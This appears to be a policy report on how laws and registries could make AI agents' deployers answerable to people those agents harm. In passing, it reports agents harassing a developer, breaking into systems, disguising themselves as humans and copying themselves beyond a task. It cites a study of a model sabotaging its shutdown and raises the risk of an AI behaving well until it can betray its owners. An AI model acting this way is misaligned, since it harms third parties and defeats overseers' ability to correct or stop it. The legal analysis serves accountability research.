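India's AI governance guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, acknowledge that the definition of an intermediary may not fit systems that generate content themselves, and that such systems may not qualify for safe harbour. They recommend that organisations give people an accessible way to report harm from AI and deal with the reports within a reasonable time. The guidelines cover deployers as well as developers, so they would apply to the garage, but they are voluntary and do not require a named officer. If the draft Rule 3(4) that MeitY published in March 2026 takes effect, and the ministry reissues its advice on AI complaints as a guideline under the rule, intermediaries would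 have to follow that advice or risk losing their safe harbour. The advice would remain voluntary for deployers like the garage.

### A representative in Korea and a contact in Singapore

South Korea's binding AI rules, launched on 22 January 2026, do not give the public a person to complain to. Singapore's voluntary rules, launched the same day, recommend providing one.

Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration's guidance for exporters, a foreign company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea. A company may also need a representative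 if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. A foreign start-up whose agent had 200,000 daily users in Korea and earned 3 billion won there could stay below the revenue and user thresholds. Before the law took effect, the ministry expected the requirement to apply to OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

The representative's job is to deal with the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the post in its translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) as a way for foreign companies to "liaise with the government". A Korean harassed by a foreign company's AI agent could write to the representative, but that job description doesn't require the representative to reply.

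The Act does more for people affected by "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems used for hiring, loans, health care and some public services. Like the EU's list, this category doesn't cover the garage's bills. Operators of high-impact systems must provide human oversight, protect users and be able to explain the system's results as far as they reasonably can. The penalties are also small. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaks the high-impact rules risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and only if it ignores a corrective order. The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines until at least the end of 2026, except where AI has caused serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

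Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, deals specifically with agents and mainly addresses the organisations that deploy them. It advises deployers to tell users which human contacts are responsible for an agent, so that users can alert those contacts if the agent malfunctions or if the users are "dissatisfied with a decision". The framework does not set a deadline for a reply or give the contacts the power to reverse the agent's decision.

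It also recommends human approval before an agent takes irreversible actions, such as sending communications or making payments. If the garage had followed that advice, somebody would have looked at the message to the man's employer before it went out. This might have prevented the harm, though a busy receptionist approving forty reminders at once might have missed the mistake.

The advice about human contacts covers people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers talking to a sales agent. The wrongly pursued man would arguably qualify once he replied to a message, but someone an agent wrote about and never contacted would not. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, describes the framework as guidance, so ignoring it would not in itself break any law. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 after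 more than 60 organisations commented.

### Blaming the agent in an American court

In the United States, the most useful law for injured third parties is a California statute that does not mention complaints. Since 1 January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that they can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's share of the fault.

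The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could therefore not have defended against a California lawsuit by arguing that the agent wrote the post on its own. The statute has no exemption for hobbyists, so it covers people the EU's AI Act does not. But the operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and Shambaugh would have had to identify the operator and pay a lawyer before any of this mattered. The statute doesn't give anyone a way to get an answer before suing.

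Existing hacking laws may also give an organisation a claim if an agent enters its computers. Baker McKenzie describes a case where a large online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. A judge ordered the agent stopped, rejecting at that stage the argument that an agent automatically has its user's permission to be there. The order has been suspended on appeal, so the question remains open.

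Congress has passed no general law on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft dated 29 June 2026, would create a registry of trustworthy agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It would also require platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to let registered agents act for their customers, according to CXM's *The Invisible Consumer* (2026), an article for customer service managers. In August, Genasci Smith and colleagues reported that the act was still a discussion draft with an uncertain future.

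Warner said his draft would make agents accountable "to the people they serve", and it would forbid providers to benefit at their users' expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues go further, proposing that developers and deployers of consumer agents owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. This is a sensible way to stop a shopping agent from steering its user towards the products that earn its maker the highest commission. But it does not protect outsiders and could make their position worse, because a perfectly loyal debt-collecting agent would press debtors harder. Lawyers also owe duties to courts and to other people, and an agent law based on loyalty would need similar duties.

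States are not clearly moving towards requiring a human contact. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal some automated decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In May 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced it with a law that, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights.

### Customers who want to speak to a person

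Consumer law has gone furthest in requiring a human who answers. Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies must comply by 28 December 2026. It covers large companies, broadly those with at least 250 employees or a turnover above €50 million, and providers of basic services such as energy, water, telecoms and passenger transport. These companies may not deal with customers only through automated systems, and must provide a person to any customer who asks for one. They must also resolve complaints within fifteen working days.

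A fifteen-day deadline like Spain's would have saved Jake Moffatt months of correspondence with Air Canada. But he reached a human, who admitted that the chatbot had misled him, and the airline still refused to pay. Spain's law guarantees a conversation with a person and a timely answer, while the customer's right to the money depends on ordinary consumer and contract law.

The EU has adopted a similar right for financial services sold at a distance. Since 19 June 2026, member states have had to apply a 2023 directive that lets consumers dealing with a chatbot or another online tool ask for human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A customer whom an insurer's agent has persuaded to buy the wrong policy may therefore be able to insist on a human, but the directive does not cover other purchases, such as furniture.

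The European Commission's 2025 consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act covered whether consumers should be able to reach a human instead of a chatbot. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to such a right. As a consumer right, it would belong to customers, so the man who received the garage's demands could not claim it, just as he cannot claim the Spanish one.

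### Whom each law helps

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a human answer? | A company's customer | An organisation whose computers an agent entered | A stranger harmed by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, complaint to an authority | In force | No | If somebody broke the Act | If somebody broke the Act; pre-release research is largely exempt | If somebody broke the Act; private operators are exempt |
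| EU AI Act, deployers' high-risk duties | From December 2027 | A person must oversee the system, not answer complaints | For listed uses | Rarely | For listed uses |
| GDPR | In force | Yes, for some significant automated decisions | Yes | No | Can demand corrections and compensation from a known controller |
| DSA and India's IT Rules | In force | DSA: users must have a contact that is not wholly automated. India: a named officer decides | For content on a platform | No, unless the agent publishes what it took | For content on a platform |
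| India's AI guidelines | Voluntary | Not specified | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | In force; most fines deferred | A representative answers to the government | For high-impact uses | No | For high-impact uses, to a limited extent |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Yes | No | Only if they interact with the agent |
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | In force | No | In court | In court | In court, if they can identify the defendant |
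| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Not specified | Protects the agent's own user | No | No |
| Spain's customer service law | Companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, at large companies and basic services | No | No |
| EU directive on distance financial services | In force | Yes, on request | Yes, for financial services | No | No |

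## How can an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

A duty to answer complaints does not help a victim who cannot find out who owes it. When an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had only a username to go on until its operator chose to come forward. By contrast, once the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were known to be OpenAI's, the authorities had someone to pursue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

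Researchers have proposed registries, identifiers and a new kind of company to connect agents to people the law can hold responsible. Most of the technology already exists, but no scheme is used widely enough yet to help a stranger trace an agent to such a person.

### Why agents are hard to identify

An AI agent is harder to trace than a person or a company because it has no body or registered address and may run on computers in several countries at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's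 network without permission. Nobody admits to running the agent identified in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

Agents can copy themselves in seconds, and each copy may do something different. One job can involve models from three companies, none of which sees the whole job. A developer may replace an agent's model and instructions bit by bit until nothing of the original is left. People who use an agent also have a reason to hide their connection to it, because they risk liability for what it does.

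A complainant does not always need to know which agent acted. If the garage's agent made seventeen copies of itself to chase unpaid bills, the man with eleven demands on his phone would need to find the garage, but not the copy that wrote to his employer.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart from one another, as separate units with stable goals. The wrongly pursued man needs only thin identity, but Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually need both.

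They compare agents to employees. If a shop worker kills a customer, the law punishes the worker and not only the employer, who may have had no way of knowing what the worker planned. The owner of an AI agent cannot check all its decisions either. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself by taking away money or computing power that it needs to reach its goals.

A penalty only works if it falls on the right agent. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what her twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. With software, it is hard to know which case applies. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments, but resisted less when told to let "the machine",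 rather than itself, be shut down. Arbel and colleagues think such behaviour may depend on what an AI counts as itself. The evidence for this is weak, because the wording had this effect on o3 but not on the other models tested.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about existing software. An agent usually has to ask a server for whatever it wants, and the server can refuse. They argue that this restraint is arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. OpenAI's agent still got into the Medicare portal, but the agency could fix the weakness without anyone punishing the agent. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will be enough for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. He wants new infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability. Thin identity would be useful whichever view is right, because somebody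 has to fix the server or pay for the damage.

### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

If the garage's owner set up an A-corp, she would have to disclose that she owned it. She would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code for signing on the A-corp's behalf. The manager could issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent read the accounts but not write to customers, and another might let it spend up to $100. A bank could check an agent's signature against a public register almost instantly. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the signature back to the token, the manager's key, the A-corp and finally the owner. The A-corp could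 not defend itself by saying that a junior agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat everything signed with the A-corp's credentials as its own act.

The authors expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. The agents would need the A-corp's money and computing power, so a manager would share wide powers only with agents whose goals matched its own. An A-corp whose manager chose badly would run out of assets and disappear. Each surviving A-corp should then behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and a court could influence it by taking its assets. This prediction is based on how companies behave and may be too hopeful, since plenty of badly organised companies survive for decades.

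The authors argue that penalties can work on software without wants or fears, because agents only need to change course when the consequences of an action change, as they already do when a tool is slow or unavailable. This is a good argument for agents that keep track of consequences over a long period, but a weaker one for an agent that exists for a minute to send a single message.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to betray its owners, and that an A-corp would give it assets in the meantime. The authors answer that courts could see and confiscate those assets, that an AI with a lawful way to gain resources would have less reason to betray its owners, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that did. But an AI planning a betrayal would presumably move its assets out of the courts' reach first.

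Another objection is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. The authors argue that the profits from automation will otherwise probably go to a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Governments can tax technology companies too, so this argument responds to the objection but isn't a reason to create A-corps.

Compensation is a more immediate problem. The authors would give owners limited liability, so that they normally lose only what they put in. Suppose the garage's owner puts €500 into an A-corp, and its agent loses the man a job paying €30,000 a year. Today he could sue the garage. With an A-corp in between, he might have to persuade a court that she had given it too little money for its risks, which is one reason courts make owners pay. The authors would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it, but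 starting with it would be safer for agents that deal with strangers.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also warn that owners could shift liability onto an agent, and they doubt that agents need legal personhood for accountability. They report, however, that Argentina's congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei for companies of this kind, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

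The case for treating an agent as a legal target is strongest when the agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper cites maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner does not appear. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or software. If the court could locate the agent, the victim would get some compensation without having to find a human.

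### How an agent identifier would work

An identifier could make an agent traceable without a new kind of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and accident records. The proposed ID consists of a unique number for one "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, and information about that instance, such as who deployed it and which incidents it has caused. A copy's ID could link to the original's, so an investigator who found one of the seventeen copies could find where it came from.

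An ID does not have to make the owner's name public. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues separate checking a person's identity from linking it to an agent, and suggest that only authorised parties might see the result. Hadfield and colleagues describe a detailed version of this idea, which participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. In the garage's case, it would work roughly like this:

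1. The garage registers its agent with an independent registry, which records the garage as the agent's "principal", the person or company it acts for.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's licence plate, it means little to a passer-by, but the registry can match it to the garage. The identifier is also "pairwise", which means that the agent shows a different one to each party it deals with, so two websites cannot use it to follow the agent around.
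3. The agent shows the identifier when it contacts someone. The recipient can ignore it, confirm that it is valid, or ask for more. The registry may hold a profile that covers the models behind the agent, what it may do and who authorised it.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim asks for the name of the principal. A neutral third party holds the sensitive data and releases it only through due process of law.

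The last step suits a bank better than it suits the man with eleven demands, because a court order could cost him more than he has lost. A registry could help him much more cheaply by forwarding his complaint to the garage without telling him its name, as a newspaper forwards replies to a box number. He would need the name only if the garage ignored him and he wanted to sue.

Arbel and colleagues are less consistent about who should see the name. They want the ownership of A-corps on record and changes of owner recorded publicly. But they also compare an A-corp's credentials to a credit card. A shop can check a card without learning much about the customer, and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless legal process requires disclosure. The same register can't work both ways, and the credit card model is better for private operators, who might otherwise have to publish their names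 to let an agent book a restaurant.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering agents in three tiers on a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would add defined attributes and legal protections as a reward for signing up. Full registration would require somebody to post a bond and accept a contract for resolving disputes. The bond is the most useful part for a stranger, because it could pay them even if the owner had no money. Werbach expects the scheme to support an insurance market without government mandates, but careless owners are the least likely to register.

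### Standards and adoption in 2026

Engineers have made the most progress on letting agents connect and log in. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol lets them communicate with each other, and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help companies manage their agents' identities. Blycha and colleagues point out that such systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes a very simple form of identification, a file on an agent's own web domain that lists its name, address and basic abilities. An anonymous operator could put anything in such a file.

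Standards for issuing identities to agents are still proposals. Drake (2026) has submitted a design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It copies the domain name system, with one authority to set policy, operators to keep the databases, and registrars to check agents and issue credentials that websites could verify with existing login software. The latest version of Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* would give each agent a permanent identifier, but it is still an individual's draft. Another draft, the IETF's *AID-1* (2026), warns that model names and access credentials do not by themselves establish identity or authority. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

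ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard with public registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each agent's identity is a token that its holder can transfer, and that the token can be created without the file that describes the agent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 21,872 blockchain addresses that had given feedback, 7% of the number that had registered agents, which implies about 300,000 registrants. On one blockchain, 108 addresses had written 29,626 pieces of feedback, and on another a single address had written all of it. Because registration is cheap and open to anyone, the study concludes that the registries certify "that a record exists rather than that it means anything". A victim who looked up an agent there might find only a wallet address and possibly fake reviews.

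The register in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would list providers rather than each agent and its owner. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cites the proposal as Senate bill S. 5051, so it seems to have moved beyond a discussion draft. Providers would certify to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill would also direct the government's standards institute to identify ways for agents to authenticate themselves to platforms.

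| Scheme | Status | Who keeps the record | What leads to the responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Academic proposal | A government registry | The owner's name, on record |
| Pseudonymous identifier | Workshop proposal | An independent registry | Legal process |
| Werbach's tiers | Academic proposal | A blockchain registry | Depends on the tier; the highest adds a bond |
| ERC-8004 | In use | Blockchain registries | Often nothing beyond a wallet address |
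| AI AGENT Act | Bill | The FTC | The provider, who may know the customer |

### India's identity rule

India already requires services to warn users that their identity may be disclosed to a victim or a person acting for the victim, but for AI-made content, the February 2026 amendment limits this to realistic synthetic images, video and sound (Gazette of India, 2026).

Asha, the physiotherapist in Nagpur with the faked picture, could try to use this against the person who made it. The rules require these services to block unlawful fakes and, as far as technically feasible, to embed an identifier in other synthetic content. If the service marks everything its tool makes, a fake it failed to block would also carry the identifier. The identifier shows which tool made the picture but not which user, so Asha would have to ask the company behind the tool to look up the account.

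The rule does not say how she should do that. The company must warn users that disclosure may follow "in accordance with applicable law", but the amendment sets no deadline, standard of proof or procedure for the user to object. AMLEGALS, an Indian law firm, describes the rule as a direct path to legal action that puts accountability above anonymity. That seems too strong, because a cautious company could insist on a court order. There is also a risk that a careless company could give a woman's name to a violent former partner who claimed to be her victim. The workshop's pseudonymous identifier is safer because its data would stay locked until a legal process had tested the claim.

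The rule could apply to the owner of an AI agent. It warns users against "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" a tool to make unlawful content, and the last phrase arguably covers someone who started an agent without asking for a particular fake. But Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the definition of synthetic content leaves out text, so the rule would not have helped Shambaugh. If the garage's agent had phoned the man's employer in the cloned voice of a real police officer, the call might count as synthetic content, but the agent's written demands would not.

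### Agents at home and stolen keys

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated in the *International AI Safety Report* that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and noted that users can modify them beyond the original developer's control. They also warned that people can use fairly simple methods to remove or forge the marks that identify AI-made content. A law requiring developers to build identifiers into their models would therefore miss the hobbyists most determined to hide.

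A hobbyist's agent on a home computer still cannot harass anyone without an internet connection, and it usually also needs an email account, a phone line or a website. If it uses its owner's accounts, he is as easy to find as any other customer, but opening accounts under false names makes him as hard to find as any other anonymous user. It makes more sense to put the duty to identify agents on the services they use than on the people who publish models.

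Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because they link an agent's actions to the wrong person. Chan, Kolt and colleagues distinguish between attackers who change an ID in transit, invent a false ID, or attach someone else's real ID to their own agent. Encryption and digital signatures stop the first two attacks. They do not help if a thief has copied the garage's private key, because everything his agent signs will look genuine.

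Short-lived tokens with narrow powers would limit the damage, and the registry could cancel a stolen key once the garage reported it. Complaints might be the first sign of the theft, and the garage could then stop the messages. It is less clear that the garage should be liable for them. Arbel and colleagues would attribute every properly signed act to the A-corp, which gives owners a strong reason to guard their keys but is harsh on the victim of a skilled thief. A fairer rule would presume that the registered owner was responsible unless she proved that somebody had stolen the key despite reasonable precautions.

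### Privacy and anonymous speech

A registry that identifies harassers can also be used to identify dissidents. Suppose a civil servant uses an agent to publish documents about corruption in her ministry. If the agent needs an identifier to post anything, the ministry could find her with a single court order. A requirement of "due process of law" protects her only as well as her country's courts do, and officials who pressed Google to remove a Russian voting app did not wait for a judge. Thieves could also break into the registry and steal a valuable list of who runs which agents and what they do with them.

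Pairwise identifiers stop websites from combining their records, but the registry can still link them all. Several competing registries would be better than one, because none would hold everyone's data, and they should have to delete old records. Chan, Wei and colleagues also mention a credential that shows a real person is behind the agent without revealing who. That would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but it would not help a victim who needed to reach the person responsible.

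Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and would still let agents without them use online services. They think IDs are most justified when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. This boundary is sensible, because people have much less claim to anonymity when their software phones strangers or moves money than when it publishes an opinion. However, an agent that only publishes, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, could remain anonymous. Its victims would have to rely on the host to take the post down or a court to order disclosure, as victims of anonymous human authors do.

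### What hosts, payment firms and websites could enforce

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough owners would register voluntarily. A business can refuse to deal with an unidentified agent, but a pedestrian hit by one has no such choice. Agents may also present false credentials, and some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to carry credentials for economically significant actions and businesses to check them. Businesses that fail to check would be jointly liable. They also suggest a lighter version for risky fields such as finance and health care, or for activities such as driving, where accidents with strangers are inevitable.

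Companies that rent out computers are well placed to help trace an agent, because each machine has a paying customer. They could ask that customer for a working contact, keep connection records for a fixed period, forward complaints, and suspend the machine if the customer did not respond. Someone who ran an agent at home or paid with a stolen card would escape these checks.

Payment firms have more power, because banks already have to verify their customers. They could refuse payments from agents without valid credentials, enforce a spending limit and freeze an account during an investigation. That would work against a fraudulent shopping agent, but not against one that writes abuse and never spends money.

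Websites have the least information for tracing an agent to a person. According to Hadfield and colleagues, the internet company Cloudflare reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human. A site can slow down or turn away visitors that admit to being agents and show no identifier, but an agent can pose as a human. Techdirt's *How To Bell The AI Cat?* says that most platforms already settle for blocking or banning attackers. A ban does little to stop an agent that can open another account. If sites made every visitor prove that they were human, the burden would fall on ordinary people, and honest agents would be the easiest to keep out.

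Stricter checks could also push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which Hadfield and colleagues note have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. That could work for models that companies run themselves, but someone with an open-weight model could train the refusal away.

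## What would a complaint duty for agent deployers need to contain?

A company that runs an AI agent would have to name a person whom anyone harmed by the agent can contact. That person would need the power to stop the agent, read its logs and correct what it has told other people. India's and the EU's platform rules supply most of the deadlines and procedures for such a duty, but they were written for companies that handle other people's posts. Several of the rules would need changes because a deployer's agent acts for the deployer.

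### What governments and researchers have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed a law requiring deployers to appoint a named grievance officer for their AI agents. The closest official text is MeitY's voluntary *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which asks deployers for complaint channels that are easy to find and work in several languages. The guidelines say some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures.

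Under a bill introduced in India, people harmed by AI would complain to an Ethics Committee rather than to an officer inside the company, according to Human Resources Director's *India proposes comprehensive AI ethics legislation*. Bharti Pardhi, a member of parliament from the ruling party, introduced it as a private member's bill, with penalties of up to 50 million rupees, according to Bar and Bench's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore for misuse*.

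The Indian government may yet propose something closer. In July 2026, MeitY's top civil servant said the ministry would begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The minister promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but it was not out by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

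In the United States, *Problem with your AI coworker?* (Dunham, 2026) discusses the idea of a "robot relations" department to handle complaints about AI at work. Such a department would help a company's own staff, but not the people outside it whom its AI agents write to.

### Four differences from platforms

India's main sanction is the loss of safe harbour, which a social network risks if it neglects complaints. This would not work on a deployer such as a letting agency, which has no immunity for its own messages. The EU's sanction, a fine of up to 6% of turnover, would be easier to apply to deployers. An agency with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined up to €30,000. However, regulators that struggle to supervise a few dozen large platforms would rarely get round to a letting agency.

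A better sanction would apply to the individual case. If a deployer ignored a complaint or failed to keep its logs, a court could presume that the complainant's account was correct. This resembles the default decisions of the EU's dispute settlement bodies, except that it would help the complainant win money. India's guidelines favour "graded liability", which depends partly on how much care a company took, so prompt correction could count in a deployer's favour. Prompt correction should not, however, reduce the compensation of someone who has already lost a job.

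Deployers would also tend to do too little about complaints, whereas platforms have reason to delete too much. A letting agency, for example, may collect its rent later if it pauses its agent. And some debtors will complain just to gain time. The duty therefore needs a pause that is easy to trigger but limited in scope.

Many complainants will not be users or customers. A tenant, for example, may deal with a letting agency that the landlord hires and pays. The duty would have to cover outsiders like her. India's and the EU's platform rules do, but Spain's right to speak to a person does not. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, a law firm's guide, notes that people who complain to regulators under the Act do not appear to need legal standing.

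A stranger contacted by the agent has no account with the deployer, so the officer needs another way to check who is complaining. The easiest way is to put a reference number in every message the agent sends. The recipient could quote it instead of sending a passport, and the officer could find the case without telling an impostor anything new about the recipient.

A platform can take down a post, but a deployer cannot take down an email its agent has already sent, and people may have read and acted on it. The remedy is a second message to everyone who received the first, so the agent must keep a list of recipients. Some payments are easier to reverse than others. A bank customer in the EU can usually get a direct debit refunded by asking within eight weeks, but recovering an ordinary transfer may depend on the recipient's cooperation.

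The officer also needs control over software that the company may not own. A platform's staff can delete a post with the platform's own tools, but a letting agency rents its agent from a vendor, which may rent the model from another company. To study how often people stop harmful AI, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept.

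Perez found that when AI caused economic or informational harm, such as fraud or deepfakes, the obstacle to stopping it was mostly a lack of clear legal authority. With agents and physical machines, it was mostly a lack of technical means. The percentages are rough because the incidents come from a public database and software classified them. But the findings suggest separate duties for the deployer, who must give someone the authority to stop the agent, and the vendor, who must build a control that works.

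### A letting agency's mistake

In an invented case, Marta rents a flat in Porto through a letting agency with six employees and 400 flats. The agency bought its AI agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's language model. Marta pays her €950 rent on time but types the wrong flat number in the payment reference, so the agent finds no payment for her flat. At 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, it emails the bank where she works to say that she owes rent, and it tells a tenant-screening company the same. At noon her manager shows her the email and postpones her promotion to a job handling customers' money.

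No single law requires the agency to do everything in this table, which combines rules from India and the EU.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The agency publishes an address and a phone line, and includes them in every message the agent sends | Before the agent starts work | India's published officer; the DSA's ban on wholly automated contact |
| Acknowledgement | The agency's software, which issues a case number | 24 hours | India's Rules 3(2) and 4 |
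| Pausing the agent | Software pauses it; only the officer can restart it | 2 hours at most | India's limit for intimate images; the AI Act's duty to suspend risky systems |
| Saving logs | The agency and the vendor | Immediately, for at least 180 days | India's 180-day rule; the AI Act's six months |
| Correction | The officer, who writes to everyone the agent told | 1 day for a warning; the full correction follows the decision | GDPR Article 19 |
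| Decision | The officer, who checks the original records and gives reasons | 7 days | India's limit for ordinary complaints; DSA Article 20 |
| Outside appeal | An independent body | 30 days | India's binding orders; the DSA's independent bodies |
| Compensation | The agency pays, then recovers what it can from the vendor | Set by the outside body or a court | GDPR Article 82 |

Marta finds the agency's address at the bottom of the email and complains at 12:30. The form immediately stops the agent from contacting outsiders about her, so the agency does not need anyone on duty at night. The agent can still write to Marta about her rent, so a real debtor has less to gain from a false complaint. Once the officer has checked the debt and restarted the agent, a second complaint about the same debt should not stop it again.

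The officer should not switch the agent off completely, because it also arranges repairs and another tenant may have a burst pipe. Perez makes a similar point about chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. But the agent may have misread other tenants' payments too, so the officer should hold all its messages to employers and screening companies until somebody has checked the unmatched payments.

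According to Perez, Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses certain serious risks, but does not specify who may order the suspension or when the system may run again. That duty has not taken effect yet and probably would not cover chasing rent. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified what evidence to preserve.

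In Marta's case, the agency needs the payment records the agent read, its instructions, the messages it sent, the recipient list and the model version. The vendor probably holds most of this, so the agency's contract must require the vendor to save it and hand it over. The model's developer may also hold a copy of the text the model processed, possibly for only a short time. The agent's explanation of its mistake is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with what happened.

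The correction is more urgent than the decision. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This rule already applies to the agency, but the GDPR generally allows it a month to respond, and by then the bank may have given the promotion to somebody else. The officer should therefore tell the bank and the screening company by Wednesday lunchtime that Marta disputes the debt and that they should not rely on the first message. Screening companies that pass such reports to other landlords need to pass on the correction too.

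This duty would be new in many places. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance documents, including North Carolina's, found that none of those in effect gave claimants an AI-specific right to have an AI-related error corrected.

The officer checks the agency's bank account, finds a €950 payment labelled with the wrong flat number, and settles the matter in a few minutes. She tells Marta that the agent treated an unmatched payment as a missing one, sends the full correction, and asks the vendor to fix the fault.

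Suppose instead that she reads only the agent's summary, which shows no payment, and rejects the complaint. Marta then needs an outside body to appeal to. Its decisions should bind the company, as those of India's appeal committees do, and it should be independent, as the EU's dispute settlement bodies are. It should also publish its reasons, which the Indian committees have not done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes India's existing remedies for harm by AI as general ones, such as complaining to the company that holds the data and then to the data protection board.

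Marta could not rely on the Indian committee or the DSA for compensation. If her promotion comes six months late and carries a raise of €200 a month, she has lost €1,200, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can claim the whole loss from the agency, which can then recover the vendor's share. But if the agency's contract with the vendor caps refunds at one month's subscription, the agency may bear most of the loss. An outside body with the power to award small sums would spare her a lawsuit.

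### Would the duty cost small firms too much?

The officer's workload depends on how much the agent does. Suppose the agency's agent sends 40 messages a month to employers and other outsiders, and one in 50 is wrong, or about ten a year. If each mistake takes three hours to fix, and another 40 people a year make unfounded complaints that take an hour each, the officer spends about 70 hours a year on complaints. A six-person firm would notice the extra work but could manage it.

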